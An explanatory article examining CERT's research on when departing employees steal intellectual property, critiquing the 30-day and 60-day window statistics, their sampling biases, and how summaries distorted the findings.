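# Theft of intellectual property by departing employees: the weeks around resignation, and what they mean for AI labs

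## What the departure window is and why employers watch it

Theft of intellectual property by departing employees is the unauthorised copying or removal of an organisation's confidential information by people who are about to leave or have just left. They typically take source code, product designs, business plans or customer lists, and tend to bring them to their next employer or use them in a business of their own. Security teams commonly hold that most of this theft happens in the weeks around a resignation, so they watch leavers more closely than any other employees.

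The belief comes largely from CERT, a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. *An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Cases* (Hanley, Dean and colleagues, 2011) stated that "most insiders steal IP within 30 days of leaving an organization" and advised employers to aim their monitoring at people who had already given notice. *A Pattern for Increased Monitoring for Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, Hanley and Mundie, 2012) turned this finding into a procedure. The personnel department tells the IT staff that someone has resigned. The IT staff then examine that person's use of valuable files over the 30 days before the last day of work and report anything suspicious to the files' owners in time to raise it at the exit interview. Monitoring is expensive, and the 30-day limit was partly meant to keep its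 cost in proportion to the risk.

Trade advice and commercial software now follow the same pattern. Dark Reading's *3 Steps to Stop Departing Employees From Pocketing Your IP* recommends scoring each employee's risk from 1 to 10 and raising it to 10 as soon as the person says they plan to leave, which triggers a review of 30 days of their online activity. The documentation for Mimecast's monitoring product Incydr describes a "Departing" watchlist and a report on each listed employee's risky activity over the last 90 days.

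### Which date the days count from

In this field, an insider is a current or former employee, contractor or partner who has or had authorised access to an organisation's systems or data. Theft of intellectual property (IP theft) means the unauthorised copying or removal of information that the organisation owns and wants to keep secret, including price lists as well as inventions. Exfiltration is a broader term for any movement of data out of the organisation's control, whether deliberate or accidental. It includes mistakes that are not theft, such as attaching the wrong spreadsheet to an external email.

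Notice is when an employee tells the employer that they will leave. Departure is the end of employment, whether by resignation or dismissal. CERT calls departure "termination", which suggests a firing to many readers, but Moore and colleagues apply the word to resignations too.

The departure window is the period around notice and departure in which theft supposedly concentrates. The phrase means little until someone says how many days the period lasts and which date they count from. Take an invented engineer who has to work a month's notice:

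| Date | Event | The 30 days before it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Accepts a rival's job offer | 16 July to 14 August |
| 1 October | Gives notice | 1 to 30 September |
| 31 October | Last day of work | 1 to 30 October |
| 7 November | IT department disables the account | 8 October to 6 November |

A file the engineer copies on 20 September falls within the 30 days before notice but not the 30 days before departure. For a file copied on 5 October, it is the other way round. The two periods do not overlap with a month's notice, but they would overlap by 16 days with two weeks' notice and would be identical if the engineer left on the day of resigning. A copy made on 20 August, five days after the engineer accepted the new job, falls outside every period in the table.

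Practitioners count from different dates. Dark Reading counts back from notice, and Moore and colleagues count back from the last day. In *Insider Threat Control*, Hanley and Montelibano (2011) wrote a search rule for email logs that counts back from when the IT department disables the account, because personnel systems do not always give security staff a simple sign that someone is leaving. That rule would not cover the hypothetical engineer's first week after notice, because the account stayed open for an extra week.

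Vendors' figures vary in the same way. Singh's *How to Keep Data Safe When Offboarding Employees*, a page from the software company CurrentWare, places 70% of IP theft in the 90 days before an employee announces their resignation. Forcepoint, another vendor, places 56% of insider theft in the 30 days before departure. Cyberhaven's *Secure employee offboarding isn't happening fast enough to prevent employee data theft* (2025) describes a spike in the 24 hours before a resignation. These figures cover different periods, so they neither confirm nor contradict one another.

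Cases can spread over months. Hanley and colleagues describe an insider who received a competitor's offer three months before resigning and lied to coworkers about it. Days before leaving, he persuaded a colleague to copy his files to an external hard drive, then came in at unusual hours to copy more to a CD. Another insider accepted a job with a foreign competitor, downloaded trade secrets to his laptop, told his employer about the job two weeks before his last day, and kept stealing until he left. An employer who watched only the notice period could have missed the start of that theft. In a third case, the theft came after departure. Two contract programmers found that their former client had left their remote access open, and they used it to download source code they claimed to own.

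### Why IP theft has its own timing

CERT sorts most insider crime into sabotage, fraud and IP theft. Sabotage is the use of information technology to harm an organisation or a person. Fraud is the unauthorised alteration of an organisation's data for personal gain, or the theft of information for a crime such as identity theft. The border with IP theft runs through the customer list: Hanley and colleagues treat a stolen list as IP, but they class it as fraud if it contains card or Social Security numbers. Cappelli, Trzeciak and Floodeen (2010), in *The Key to Successful Monitoring for Detection of Insider Attacks*, set out the typical case of each crime:

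| | Sabotage | Fraud | IP theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Former technical staff, such as system administrators | Current staff in low-level, non-technical posts | Current scientists, engineers, programmers and salespeople |
| Access | Unauthorised | Authorised | Authorised |
| When | Outside working hours | In working hours | In working hours |
| Where | Remotely | At work | At work |

Employees who commit fraud have a reason to stay in their jobs. A clerk who sells fraudulent driving licences, for example, loses that income by resigning. The seventh edition of CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) describes a trader who built a secret way into his firm's trading system and used it to hide losses of nearly $700 million over several years. Sabotage is more often an act of revenge, and the departure itself may be the grievance. In another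 case from the guide, a dismissed director of information technology waited about a month, logged in with an administrator account that the company had failed to remove, and deleted about 1,000 files from its web server.

People who steal IP seldom want to sell it. According to the chapter on IP theft in InformIT's *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats*, they wanted an advantage in a new job, in a competing business of their own, or with a foreign government or organisation. CERT's researchers had expected the motive to be money. Someone changing jobs needs to take the material only once. They have little use for a private copy while they can still open the files at work, but they have to make it before they lose access. That is a good reason to expect copying close to departure.

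Losing access is a weaker reason to expect copying in the final weeks than it first appears. Employees must copy files before they lose access, but they can start much earlier. They know about the new job before the employer does, and they choose when to give notice. Moore and colleagues themselves illustrate their procedure with a fictional software developer, Steve, whom a friend recruits to a rival start-up. Steve downloads source code piece by piece over the last six months of the year, takes the final large component early in December, and only then resigns, with effect from the end of the year. A search of the 30 days before his departure would find the December download but miss those from the previous five months. That might be enough to raise an alarm, but it would not show the company everything he had taken.

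### CERT and its collection of cases

The US Department of Defense set up CERT in 1988, after the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disrupted the forerunner of the internet. CERT is part of the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre that Carnegie Mellon runs. CERT began collecting insider cases in 2001 for a joint study with the US Secret Service. The third edition of the institute's *Common Sense Guide* reports that the study covered 150 cases in American critical infrastructure between 1996 and 2002.

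The collection passed 550 cases by early 2011 and 3,000 by 2021. IP theft was the smallest of the three main categories in 2011, with 83 cases against 168 of fraud and 120 of sabotage. The 30-day claim is based on just 48 cases. For each case in the collection, CERT's staff record what the insider took, the method used, how the victim found out, and how the insider had behaved towards coworkers. Their sources range from detailed investigators' notes and interviews to media reports. Because media reports often leave out how an attack worked, the database computes a rough quality score for each case to show analysts which ones need more research.

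Almost all of this material comes from the courts. Gardner and colleagues describe a repository of publicly disclosed incidents that ended in a conviction or a finding of liability. The statistics in Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) come mainly from federal criminal courts and exclude cases that were dismissed or settled out of court. Few incidents reach court. Hanley and colleagues cite a 2010 survey, which CERT helped to run, whose respondents said that organisations handled 72% of insider incidents internally, without legal action or the police. CERT's figures therefore leave out cases in which a company notices the copying, recovers its files and quietly lets the person go.

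CERT's collection also contains no innocent people for comparison, so it can show that thieves sent large emails before they left, but not how many honest employees did the same before leaving. Cappelli and colleagues warned that because they had data only on criminals, their recommendations could produce a high rate of false flags, meaning alerts about people who have done nothing wrong.

### Logging everyone, reviewing a few

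Many employers can record most of what their staff do on company systems. Gardner and colleagues list more than 20 kinds of technical log. Mail logs can show messages to competitors, file servers record who opened which document, and web proxies record visits to webmail and file-sharing sites. Printers, remote connections and door badges also leave records. Some actions, such as copying a local file to a memory stick, leave no trace on the network, so the employer needs software on the employee's machine to detect them. Other software gathers these records in one place, where an analyst can search them together or set rules that raise an alert.

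Computers write such records automatically, whether a company has ten employees or ten thousand. Storage and software cost money, and Gardner and colleagues caution that licence fees can make the most complete systems unaffordable, but staff to review the records are scarcer. Someone has to decide whether a given transfer was theft or work, which may mean finding out what the employee's job required that week. This is especially hard with IP theft because, as the InformIT chapter explains, thieves usually take the same files they handle in their normal jobs, at work and during business hours. Saboteurs may reveal themselves beforehand by planting malicious code or creating a hidden account, but with IP theft there is often nothing to detect until the copying is under way.

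Hanley and Montelibano's email rule picks out messages sent outside the organisation that exceed 50,000 bytes, the size of one modest attachment. Many innocent employees send that much on an ordinary working day. The two researchers warned that running such rules on a whole workforce would generate a large number of false flags, and they meant this one for employees within 30 days of departure.

Cappelli and colleagues describe the general policy as "Continuous Logging, Targeted Monitoring", meaning that the employer records everyone all the time and analysts read the records of a few. A resignation is a convenient way to pick the few, since the employee announces it and analysts can still search the earlier logs if the company has kept them. Moore and colleagues ask for at least 30 days of stored logs, so that the search works even when someone quits without warning. Gardner and colleagues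 tell reviewers to examine at least the 90 days before the resignation and everything the person does from then on.

Whether this is a good use of analysts' time depends on three questions. Do thefts concentrate near departure, or do CERT's court cases only make it seem so? Does watching leavers catch much of the theft, given that the thief chooses when to resign? And does a practice based on cases of engineers with CDs and memory sticks also work for AI researchers who move between rival labs, and who may take what they know as well as what they can copy?

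## Who stole, why and when in CERT's 48 court cases

CERT's claim about the last 30 days comes from a comparison of 48 prosecutions. For *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (2011), Moore, Cappelli and colleagues searched court records, news archives and the web for crimes that were committed in the United States, prosecuted in an American court, and documented well enough to explain what the insider did.

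The cases were not a random sample, and the team warned that nobody could generalise its findings "with any degree of confidence" to other thefts. Studying only people who ended up in court introduced a further bias. The team wanted to understand how such thefts come about and offered its conclusions as hypotheses for other researchers to test.

Of the 48 insiders, 92% were men and 56% held technical posts. Three-quarters still worked for the organisation when they stole from it, and about two-thirds had already accepted another job or started a competing company. They took software or source code in 31% of the cases, product information such as designs and formulas in 31%, business plans in 17% and customer lists or data in 15%.

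Of the 48 IP thieves, 56% committed their crime within a month of leaving, compared with 9% of insiders across CERT's whole collection, which also covers fraud and sabotage. Both groups come from similar public records, so a bias towards prosecuted cases cannot easily explain such a wide gap. The comparison is good evidence that IP theft is more closely linked to changing jobs than other insider crimes are.

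Moore and colleagues explain motives with system dynamics models, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, for example from a refused request to dissatisfaction. A loop of arrows can show factors reinforcing one another, so that a feeling keeps growing, or holding one another in check, as when fear of detection restrains a would-be thief. The team did not run simulations with the diagrams. The diagrams are informed guesses by people who had read the case files, including a clinical psychologist, whereas the percentages are counts of what was in the files.

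No single sequence of events fitted all 48 cases, so after long discussion CERT's team settled on two patterns. The team assigned 27 cases to the "Entitled Independent" and 21 to the "Ambitious Leader", but noted that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

### The Entitled Independent

The Entitled Independent acts mostly alone and takes material to a new job or a side business. The process starts innocently, when an employee puts time into a product or a customer list and comes to see it as partly theirs. Praise can strengthen the feeling. One of the researchers met an employee, already a serious risk, whose employer had told him that his work had saved the company "millions of dollars". Most people do good work without concluding that they own it, so the model also includes a predisposition to feel entitled.

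The evidence for this sense of ownership is thin. Twenty of the 27 took material from their own area of work, but only ten had helped to develop it. Eleven had signed an agreement about intellectual property with their employer. Moore and colleagues report that 60% had done at least one of these, and they count this as support for entitlement. A signed agreement is odd support, since it gives the employee a reason to know that the work belongs to someone else. The team concedes that entitlement is hard to measure without interviewing the insiders as a group.

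Programmers fit the idea better. In the 50 thefts that Hanley and colleagues examined, insiders often said they owned the code they had written and could take it with them, though defendants might well say so whether or not they believed it when they took the code.

Next, the employer turns down the employee's request for a raise, a promotion or a move to another site, or the employee faces a possible layoff. After one such refusal, an employee stole the client database and, as he left, threatened to put the company out of business. Cases like his are not typical. Only nine of the 27 showed signs of dissatisfaction, so an employer who watched for angry staff would have missed most of them.

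The job offer matters more in the model, because an employee who plans to join a competitor has a use for the material and feels less loyal to the old employer. A third of the Entitled Independents used what they took to get a new job or to help a new employer, but 37% had no specific purpose and took it in case they ever needed it. After losing his job, one man broke into his old office to find out how far his former colleagues had got with a product he had helped to develop.

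Fear of detection seems to have had little effect at this point. Only six of the 27 actively deceived their employer. One told his manager when he resigned that he had no job to go to, although he had already told a coworker about his new job at a competitor. Most planned little and copied late. Fourteen stole within a month of resigning, and only five had started more than a month before they left.

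### The Ambitious Leader

In an Ambitious Leader case, someone recruits insiders to steal for a larger purpose. At a securities firm, the head of the public finance department had his staff collect documents for a competitor. Over one weekend he submitted resignation letters for himself and every recruit, and they all started work at the competitor the following week.

The leader can also be an outsider. A woman looking for a new job met someone online who falsely claimed to own a competing business. She was reluctant to send him confidential information, but she sent more and more as the friendship grew and the requests continued. Moore and colleagues connect her behaviour with the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue with a plan because one has already put so much into it. An accomplice also has other reasons to continue, because other people depend on them and, after the first transfer,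 they have a crime to hide.

These insiders had clearer aims than the Entitled Independents. In 11 of the 21 cases, the insider planned a competing product or planned to lure away the employer's clients. In eight, the insider helped a competitor that was to be their next employer, and in two, the insider sold the information. The leader's promise of greater rewards motivated these insiders more than grievances did, and only two of the cases showed any sign of dissatisfaction.

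Insiders with larger aims had to prepare. In nine cases they set up a new business, in nine they coordinated with a competing organisation, and in eight they gathered information before the theft itself. In 11 cases the lead insider had permission to use only part of the material they wanted. They could recruit colleagues who had access to the rest, or ask for more access themselves. One woman persuaded her supervisor to put her on a sensitive project a few weeks before she left the country with a company laptop. Dividing up access therefore makes the theft harder and forces the leader to involve more people, any of whom may attract attention.

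Deception was about twice as common in this group as among the Entitled Independents. One insider lied when asked directly whether he had returned all the company's software and documents, and later used the software to build a competing product abroad. Moore and colleagues report some behavioural or technical warning sign in all 21 cases, though such signs are much easier to recognise after a conviction. One insider had for several years travelled abroad and logged in remotely in a suspicious pattern while claiming to be on sick leave.

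At least 12 of the 21 Ambitious Leader cases involved a single insider, although the name suggests a group. Only nine of all 48 cases, about 19%, involved two or more insiders working together. The team also counted people who stole to benefit a foreign company or government as leaders, treating loyalty to another country as a kind of recruitment. It therefore put all 12 cases with a foreign beneficiary in the Ambitious Leader group.

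### The two patterns compared

Moore and colleagues give percentages. The numbers of people in brackets follow from them.

| | Entitled Independent (27) | Ambitious Leader (21) | All cases (48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stole within a month of resignation | 52% (14) | 62% (13) | 56% (27) |
| Began stealing more than a month before departure | 19% (5) | 43% (9) | 29% (14) |
| Planned more than a month before departure | 33% (9) | 71% (15) | 50% (24) |
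| Showed signs of dissatisfaction | 33% (9) | 10% (2) | 23% (11) |
| Deceived the employer | 22% (6) | 43% (9) | 31% (15) |
| Stole despite an IP agreement | 41% (11) | 48% (10) | 44% (21) |
| Stole from own area of work | 74% (20) | 86% (18) | 79% (38) |
| Had helped to develop the material | 37% (10) | 62% (13) | 48% (23) |

The bottom two rows don't fit the theory well. Moore and colleagues hypothesize that Entitled Independents are more likely than Ambitious Leaders to take material from their own area and to have helped develop it, but in their own counts both were more common among Ambitious Leaders. If helping to make something leads people to feel they own it, that feeling should have been at least as common among Ambitious Leaders.

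Twenty-one people in the table stole despite having signed an agreement, but the study cannot show whether agreements work because it has no record of people who were deterred by one. Only a few of the Ambitious Leader cases involved an insider who had signed an agreement and then made no attempt to deceive the employer. Moore and colleagues infer that a company that makes its ownership plain may push thieves into hiding what they do, which gives it a chance to detect the deception as well as the theft.

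### What the 56% measures

The 56% means that 27 of the 48 insiders took at least some material within the month. It doesn't measure what share of the material, or of all acts of copying, fell in that month. One engineer might copy 50 files a month for a year, up to the day of leaving, and another might copy 600 files in the final week. Each would count once towards the 56%, but a search of the final month would find everything the second engineer took and only a twelfth of what the first did.

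Some of the 27 people who stole within the month were also among the 14 who began earlier, but Moore and colleagues do not report how many. If the month is the same in both rows of the table, between 13 (27%) and 26 (54%) of the 48 insiders stole only in that month. The lower figure applies if all 14 early starters were still copying in the final month, and the higher one if the overlap was as small as the figures allow. Fewer than a third of the insiders kept stealing for more than a month. Depending on the overlap, between 8 and 21 people are in neither row. Some of them may have stolen after they left, and in other cases the files may have lacked dates.

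It is also unclear which month the 56% figure refers to. Moore and colleagues count from resignation in their main table but from departure in an appendix. For anyone who works a month's notice, as the invented engineer did, those are separate periods.

Later CERT publications use one reading or the other. In *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*, Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013) carefully restate the result as over half of the insiders stealing at least some of the information within 30 days of departure. In *Spotlight On*, Collins, Spooner and colleagues (2013) write that most employees who steal IP do so within 30 days "before or after leaving". That period is 60 days long, and the person should have no access during the second half. An employer that remembers only the "30 days" could easily search the wrong month.

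### Planners tend to start early

Ambitious Leaders began stealing more than a month before departure in 43% of cases, compared with 19% for Entitled Independents. They also planned further ahead, but that difference partly results from how the team sorted the cases. Moore, Cappelli and colleagues noted in *Insider Theft of Intellectual Property for Business Advantage* (2009), an earlier version of the study with 35 cases, that recruiting people inherently requires planning.

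The difference in starting dates does not follow from the definition in the same way, but it is based on only 14 people. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small tables, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about 11% of the time if the two groups were equally likely to start early. The pattern is plausible, but the sample is too small to establish it.

The group matters because it includes all 12 thefts for a foreign beneficiary, and the average financial impact of such thefts was more than four times that of domestic ones. Moore and colleagues do not report separate dates for the 12, so the table does not show whether foreign cases in particular start early. Some individual cases did, including that of a woman who passed documents to a competing organisation abroad for almost two years before she resigned.

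*Spotlight On* (Spooner, Cappelli and colleagues, 2009) describes a researcher who had worked for a manufacturer for over ten years. Two months before leaving, he signed a contract with a foreign competitor. Over those two months he downloaded thousands of documents, more than ten times as many as the next-heaviest user, many of them unrelated to his own projects. His employer looked into the downloads only after he said where he was going, just a few weeks before his last day. A search of his last 30 days there would have covered roughly half of the period when he was copying.

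In another case from Collins and colleagues, an engineer at a car manufacturer downloaded design specifications nearly two years before leaving and used them to help him look for work at competitors. About a year and a half after the download, he accepted a job with a foreign electronics company, but he stayed at the manufacturer for another two months. The night before he left for good, he copied thousands more documents to an external drive. He sent his resignation letter two weeks later, from abroad. A review that waited for the letter would have begun when he and the documents were already out of the country.

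Ambitious Leaders were nonetheless slightly more likely than Entitled Independents to steal within a month of resigning (62% against 52%). Those who start stealing early usually continue until close to their resignation. A search of the final month could have found theft in 13 of the 21 Ambitious Leader cases, but it could not have brought back material that had already gone. Collins and colleagues point out that recovery is especially hard once the material has left the United States.

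Some thefts have no connection with a departure. Collins and colleagues also describe a case in which a foreign company paid a senior research engineer more than $150,000 over more than five years for his employer's trade secrets. The employer found out by chance, when it interviewed a job applicant who had worked for the foreign company. The engineer had given nobody a reason to review him as a departing employee.

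### How the figures changed between versions

The 2009 version covered 35 cases, and its authors left out people who stole mainly for money. By 2011 they had 48 cases and included two in which the insider sold the information. The overall figures changed as follows:

| | 2009 (35 cases) | 2011 (48 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Stole within a month of resignation | 65% | 56% |
| Began more than a month before departure | 21% | 29% |
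| Planned more than a month ahead | 59% | 50% |
| Stole despite an IP agreement | 44% | 44% |
| Benefited a foreign entity | 26% | 25% |

Both timing figures tie the thefts slightly less closely to the final month in the 2011 study than in the earlier one. The 2011 study is not an independent check on the earlier one, because the same team probably counted most of the same people again. If all 35 earlier cases are among the 48, only 13 were new.

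The 65% is also doubtful. The 2009 paper gave figures of 56% for Entitled Independents and 67% for Ambitious Leaders. The team reported that the cases were split about evenly between the two groups, so the overall figure should have been near 61%. An appendix to the same paper says that 37%, or 13 people, stole within a month of departure. That is hard to reconcile with the later study. Even if all 13 new cases had involved theft in the final month, the total would have been 26, but the 2011 study's 56% implies 27. The researchers may have handled cases without dates differently between calculations. The 2011 figures are at least consistent with one another, which is a good reason to prefer 56%.

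The team changed its wording as the numbers changed. In 2009 it concluded that Ambitious Leader thefts were more likely to happen close to the insider's departure. In 2011 it wrote only that "at least some of the theft" often happened close to departure, and it added the hypothesis that Ambitious Leaders start stealing early.

The link between foreign beneficiaries and Ambitious Leaders weakened as CERT collected more cases. In both versions, every case with a foreign beneficiary had involved an Ambitious Leader (nine of nine, then 12 of 12). By 2013 Collins and colleagues had 29 cases with a foreign beneficiary, and they classed ten of them as Entitled Independents. These were mostly people who had approached a foreign company themselves, hoping for a job or other personal gain, and who received no apparent help with the theft. A foreign beneficiary is therefore a poor predictor of how an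 insider will behave.

In the larger group, insiders planned ahead in 26 of the 29 cases and tried to cover their tracks in 27, for instance by deleting files or lying in exit interviews. Collins and colleagues say that most of these insiders stole shortly before resigning or taking another position, but they give no figure to compare with the 56%.

CERT's collection is now much larger, but its advice on timing still draws on the early work. In 2021, Gardner and colleagues recommended that employers review a leaver's activity for at least 30 days before and 30 days after departure, citing CERT research from 2011 and feedback from people who run such programmes.

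## How wide the window is, and how far the estimate can be trusted

Searching 60 days of logs takes more work than searching 30, so an employer needs to know how many more thefts the extra month would reveal. The number of people who stole in their final month isn't enough to work this out. Moore and colleagues tried to answer the question in their 2013 paper, where they estimated that about 70% of last thefts occurred in the final 60 days of employment.

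CERT had already published its procedure for reviewing departing employees, a reusable solution of the type software designers call a "pattern". Designers generally want three successful uses before they accept a pattern, but Moore and colleagues knew of no organisation that had tried theirs. They therefore decided to treat it as a hypothesis and test it on past cases, estimating what percentage of thefts an employer could have detected by reviewing a short period before departure.

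### From 93 cases to 26

CERT's collection held 93 cases of IP theft at the time. The researchers looked for cases in which the insider stole before leaving and left before anyone discovered the theft. They excluded 45 because the events happened in a different order or the file did not record the order. Another 22 met the conditions but had missing, incomplete or inexact dates. That left 26 cases with dates accurate to within a day. In most of these, the dates came from only one source, so the researchers could not cross-check them.

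For each case, the researchers recorded the last confirmed theft event before departure. A theft event is a single unauthorised transfer of data off the organisation's network or out of its premises. If an engineer emailed designs home on 40 evenings, they recorded only the fortieth. They then counted the days from that event to the end of employment, so the window is measured back from the day the employee left, not the day they gave notice.

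The study included only people who left their jobs, 26 in all, and excluded anyone whose employer dismissed them after discovering the theft. Its result can describe when thieves who left did their last copying, but it cannot show what share of all IP theft is committed by people who leave.

The 22 undated cases add more doubt. If 18 of the 26 dated thefts, or about 70%, fell in the last 60 days, the share among all 48 qualifying cases could be anywhere from 38% to 83%, depending on when the undated thefts happened. (These are not the same 48 people as in the 2011 study, a quarter of whom had already left when they stole.) The extremes are unlikely, but the dated cases could plausibly be biased towards recent thefts, because investigators often date a theft from logs and companies delete old logs. A download in someone's last fortnight is therefore more likely to have an exact date than one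 from the year before.

### The curve

Moore and colleagues expected the last thefts to follow a "nonlinear distribution", because they thought insiders make decisions faster as their departure approaches. That prediction rules out little except an even spread. They used Crystal Ball, a statistics package, to compare five standard distributions against the 26 intervals, and the geometric distribution fitted best.

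A geometric distribution describes how long one waits for an event that has the same chance of happening at every attempt. Here each attempt is a day, counted backwards from departure. If the last theft has not turned up on any of the days already counted, the chance that it falls on the next one is p = 0.02049, or about 2%. The chance that it doesn't is 1 − p, and the chance of going n days without finding it is (1 − p)^n. The share of last thefts within n days of departure is therefore:

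1 − (1 − p)^n

For 30 days, 0.97951^30 is about 0.54, which leaves 46% of last thefts inside the period. Other periods give these results:

| Days before departure | Share of last thefts within that period |
|---|---|
| 7 | 13% |
| 14 | 25% |
| 21 | 35% |
| 30 | 46% |
| 60 | 71% |
| 90 | 84% |
| 130 | 93% |

On this curve, the average gap between last theft and departure is 1/p, or about 49 days, and half of the last thefts fall within 34 days of departure. Searching the 30 days before departure covers 46% of last thefts, the previous 30 days add 25 percentage points, and the 30 before that add 13. Moore and colleagues noted that searching back beyond about 130 days adds very little.

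The reported percentages, "almost exactly 70%" for 60 days and slightly more than 30% for three weeks, come from a plot of 1,000 artificial data sets that Crystal Ball drew from the curve. The formula itself gives a little more in both cases. The simulation allowed for gaps that did not occur among the 26 cases, but it could not add any information about insiders, because all the artificial data came from a curve based on those 26 people. With a sample that small, chance alone leaves a wide margin of error. If 18 of 26 last thefts fell within 60 days, a 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 50% to 84%.

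### A curve that failed its own test

The geometric curve fitted best of the five, but still badly. Moore and colleagues ran a chi-square test, which compares the number of cases in each range of days with the number the curve predicts. The test gave a p-value of 0.017 (a different quantity from the daily chance p). If last thefts followed the curve, a mismatch this large would occur in fewer than two samples out of a hundred, and researchers usually reject a fit when the p-value is below 0.05. Small samples often fail to expose a poor fit, so a rejection with only 26 cases suggests a substantial mismatch.

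They reported the failure and acknowledged that the best-fit distribution could be wrong, but used the curve anyway. They had few cases and described the results as preliminary, but argued that the simulation gave better guidance than the raw data alone. They also considered the curve cautious, because it implied a longer search than the raw data did to find the same share of last thefts.

Their point about caution implies that the last thefts in the 26 cases were closer to departure than the curve suggests, at least over the periods the researchers had in mind. That could happen if most of the insiders last copied files days or weeks before leaving, while a few last did so many months before and raised the average to seven weeks. A geometric curve has only one adjustable number, so it cannot match both groups.

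The 2011 study provides a rough check on the curve. Anyone who stole something in their last 30 days also made their last theft in that period, so the two studies' figures for it should be comparable. The curve puts the share at 46%, whereas 56% of the 48 insiders in the 2011 study stole within a month of leaving. The curve also implies that 54% of insiders made their last theft more than 30 days before departure, and so had started by then, but only 29% had started that early in the 2011 study. The samples differ, some of the 2011 cases may have lacked dates, and it is unclear which month the 2011 figures refer to. Even so, both comparisons suggest that the curve places too many thefts too long before departure.

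That error is on the safe side for an employer deciding how many days of logs to search. In cases like these 26, a 60-day search would probably cover more than 71% of last thefts.

### What the last theft leaves out

The study counts only each insider's last theft, however many times they stole. That suited its purpose, because an employer who finds one theft before the person leaves can confront them and look for the rest. But it makes the departure window look more important than it is, because the earlier thefts it leaves out happened further from departure. Steve, CERT's fictional developer, would appear in the data only as someone who stole about four weeks before leaving.

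A more extreme example shows how far apart the two measures can be. Suppose each insider in a group works somewhere for 730 days and has the same 2.049% chance (p) of stealing something each day, regardless of when they will leave. The chance that their last theft falls within n days of departure is then 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is the curve that Crystal Ball fitted. About 71% would have their last theft in the final 60 days, but they would each steal about 15 times on average, and only 8% of those thefts would fall in that period.

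The geometric curve could therefore describe either insiders who steal once, shortly before they leave, or insiders who steal at a steady rate for years. Moore and colleagues had expected insiders to steal faster as their departure approached, but the curve they found would also appear if none of them did.

Most real insiders were unlike the imaginary group, since fewer than a third of the 48 people in the 2011 study kept stealing for more than a month. The earlier count of when people started stealing gives good reason to think that most thieves in CERT's cases concentrated their copying near departure. The 2013 curve adds little to that evidence.

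The 2013 paper also uses the word "last" inconsistently. The results section refers to 70% of last theft events, the abstract to about 70% of insider IP thieves whom an employer could catch, and the conclusion to insiders who stole within 60 days of departure 70% of the time. To catch 70% of thieves, a reviewer would have to recognise every one of those last thefts among the person's ordinary work. The researchers left the question of how to distinguish theft from ordinary work for later.

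### Thefts that never reached the sample

All 26 cases came from American courts. Moore and colleagues warned that the results might not hold in other countries, where people may work longer after resigning. A more basic problem is that court cases leave out the insider events that organisations handle internally, which made up 72% of events in a survey that Hanley and colleagues cite.

Those missing events could change the estimate a great deal. Suppose the curve's 71% is right for the 28% of events not handled internally. If 30% of the events handled internally also fell within 60 days of departure, the share for all events would be about 42%. If 90% did, it would be about 85%. The court cases alone therefore establish little about the overall share. These sums are only an illustration, because the survey covered all kinds of insider events, not only IP theft.

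It is unclear whether court records make thefts look closer to departure than they usually are, or further from it. A company that finds a memory stick in a departing employee's bag on the last afternoon may take it back and let the matter drop, so that late theft would not appear in court records. The study would have excluded it even if it had gone to court, because the employer discovered it before the person left. On the other hand, someone who copies thousands of files the night before joining a competitor is easier to prosecute than someone who copied a few files two years earlier for no clear reason. Late thefts would then be overrepresented among the cases that reach court.

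Undetected thefts are a harder problem. Moore and colleagues wrote in 2012 that organisations regularly fail to detect IP theft and, when they do detect it, struggle to establish who was responsible. If employers look harder at people who are leaving, they will find more of the thefts that happen near a departure, whatever their true share of all thefts.

Suppose that 30 of 100 thefts fall in the departure window, and that employers discover half of those but only a tenth of the other 70. They would know of 15 thefts in the window and seven outside it, so 68% of the known thefts would fall in the window. A researcher with complete and accurate files on all 22 would conclude that about two-thirds of theft happens near departure, when the true figure is 30%.

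The size of this distortion depends on how much likelier employers are to discover a theft inside the window than one outside it. If the true share in the window is w, and a theft there is r times as likely to come to light, the share among known cases is:

rw / (rw + 1 − w)

In the example r is 5. Working backwards from a known share of 71% gives the true share for different values of r:

| How much likelier employers are to discover a theft in the window | True share that would produce a known share of 71% |
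|---|---|
| Equally likely | 71% |
| Twice as likely | 55% |
| Five times as likely | 33% |
| Ten times as likely | 20% |

CERT could not measure r, because that would take a count of undiscovered thefts. For the 26 cases it may have been fairly low. All of these insiders had left before anyone discovered the theft, so no review during their notice period had caught them. Steve's employer investigated only after customers began cancelling orders because they could get similar software more cheaply elsewhere. When a rival product exposes a theft in this way, the discovery doesn't depend on how long before leaving the thief copied the code.

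Even then, the employer has to check its logs to find out when the copying happened. A company that keeps 90 days of logs can find copying from the final weeks but may have no record of earlier copying. The bias is also likely to grow as more employers follow CERT's advice. A company that examines only departing employees will find theft only among them, and anyone who later studies its cases will think the advice was right.

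### Where "70% within 30 days" came from

Many security staff know CERT's findings only from summaries, which lost important details early on, some of them at CERT itself. In the body of their 2012 paper, Moore and colleagues wrote that well over half of the insiders had stolen "at least some of the information" within 30 days of termination. In the abstract, they wrote only that many insiders who stole IP did so within 30 days.

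Journalists and vendors altered the finding further. Infosecurity Magazine, covering a report co-written by the psychologist Eric Shaw, wrote that more than half of IP thieves steal the data within 30 days of leaving, implying that they took all of it then. SecurityWeek paraphrased CERT's Dawn Cappelli as saying that most malicious insiders strike after they leave, typically within 30 days of resignation, which fits sabotage better than IP theft. Forcepoint's *The Definitive Guide to Preventing Departing Employee Data Theft* presented a share of people as a share of thefts. The security company Cyderes was more careful, keeping the words "at least some" and explaining that the window lasts 60 days, with 30 on each side of the departure. Readers could still confuse that period with the 60 days in the 2013 study, all of which come before departure.

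The earliest traceable version of "70% within 30 days" is in the 2013 edition of Verizon's annual survey of security incidents, the *Data Breach Investigations Report*. It came out in April, a month after the 26-case study. A box on CERT's research lists warning signs of a malicious insider. According to one entry, in more than 70% of IP theft cases, insiders stole the information within 30 days of announcing their resignation.

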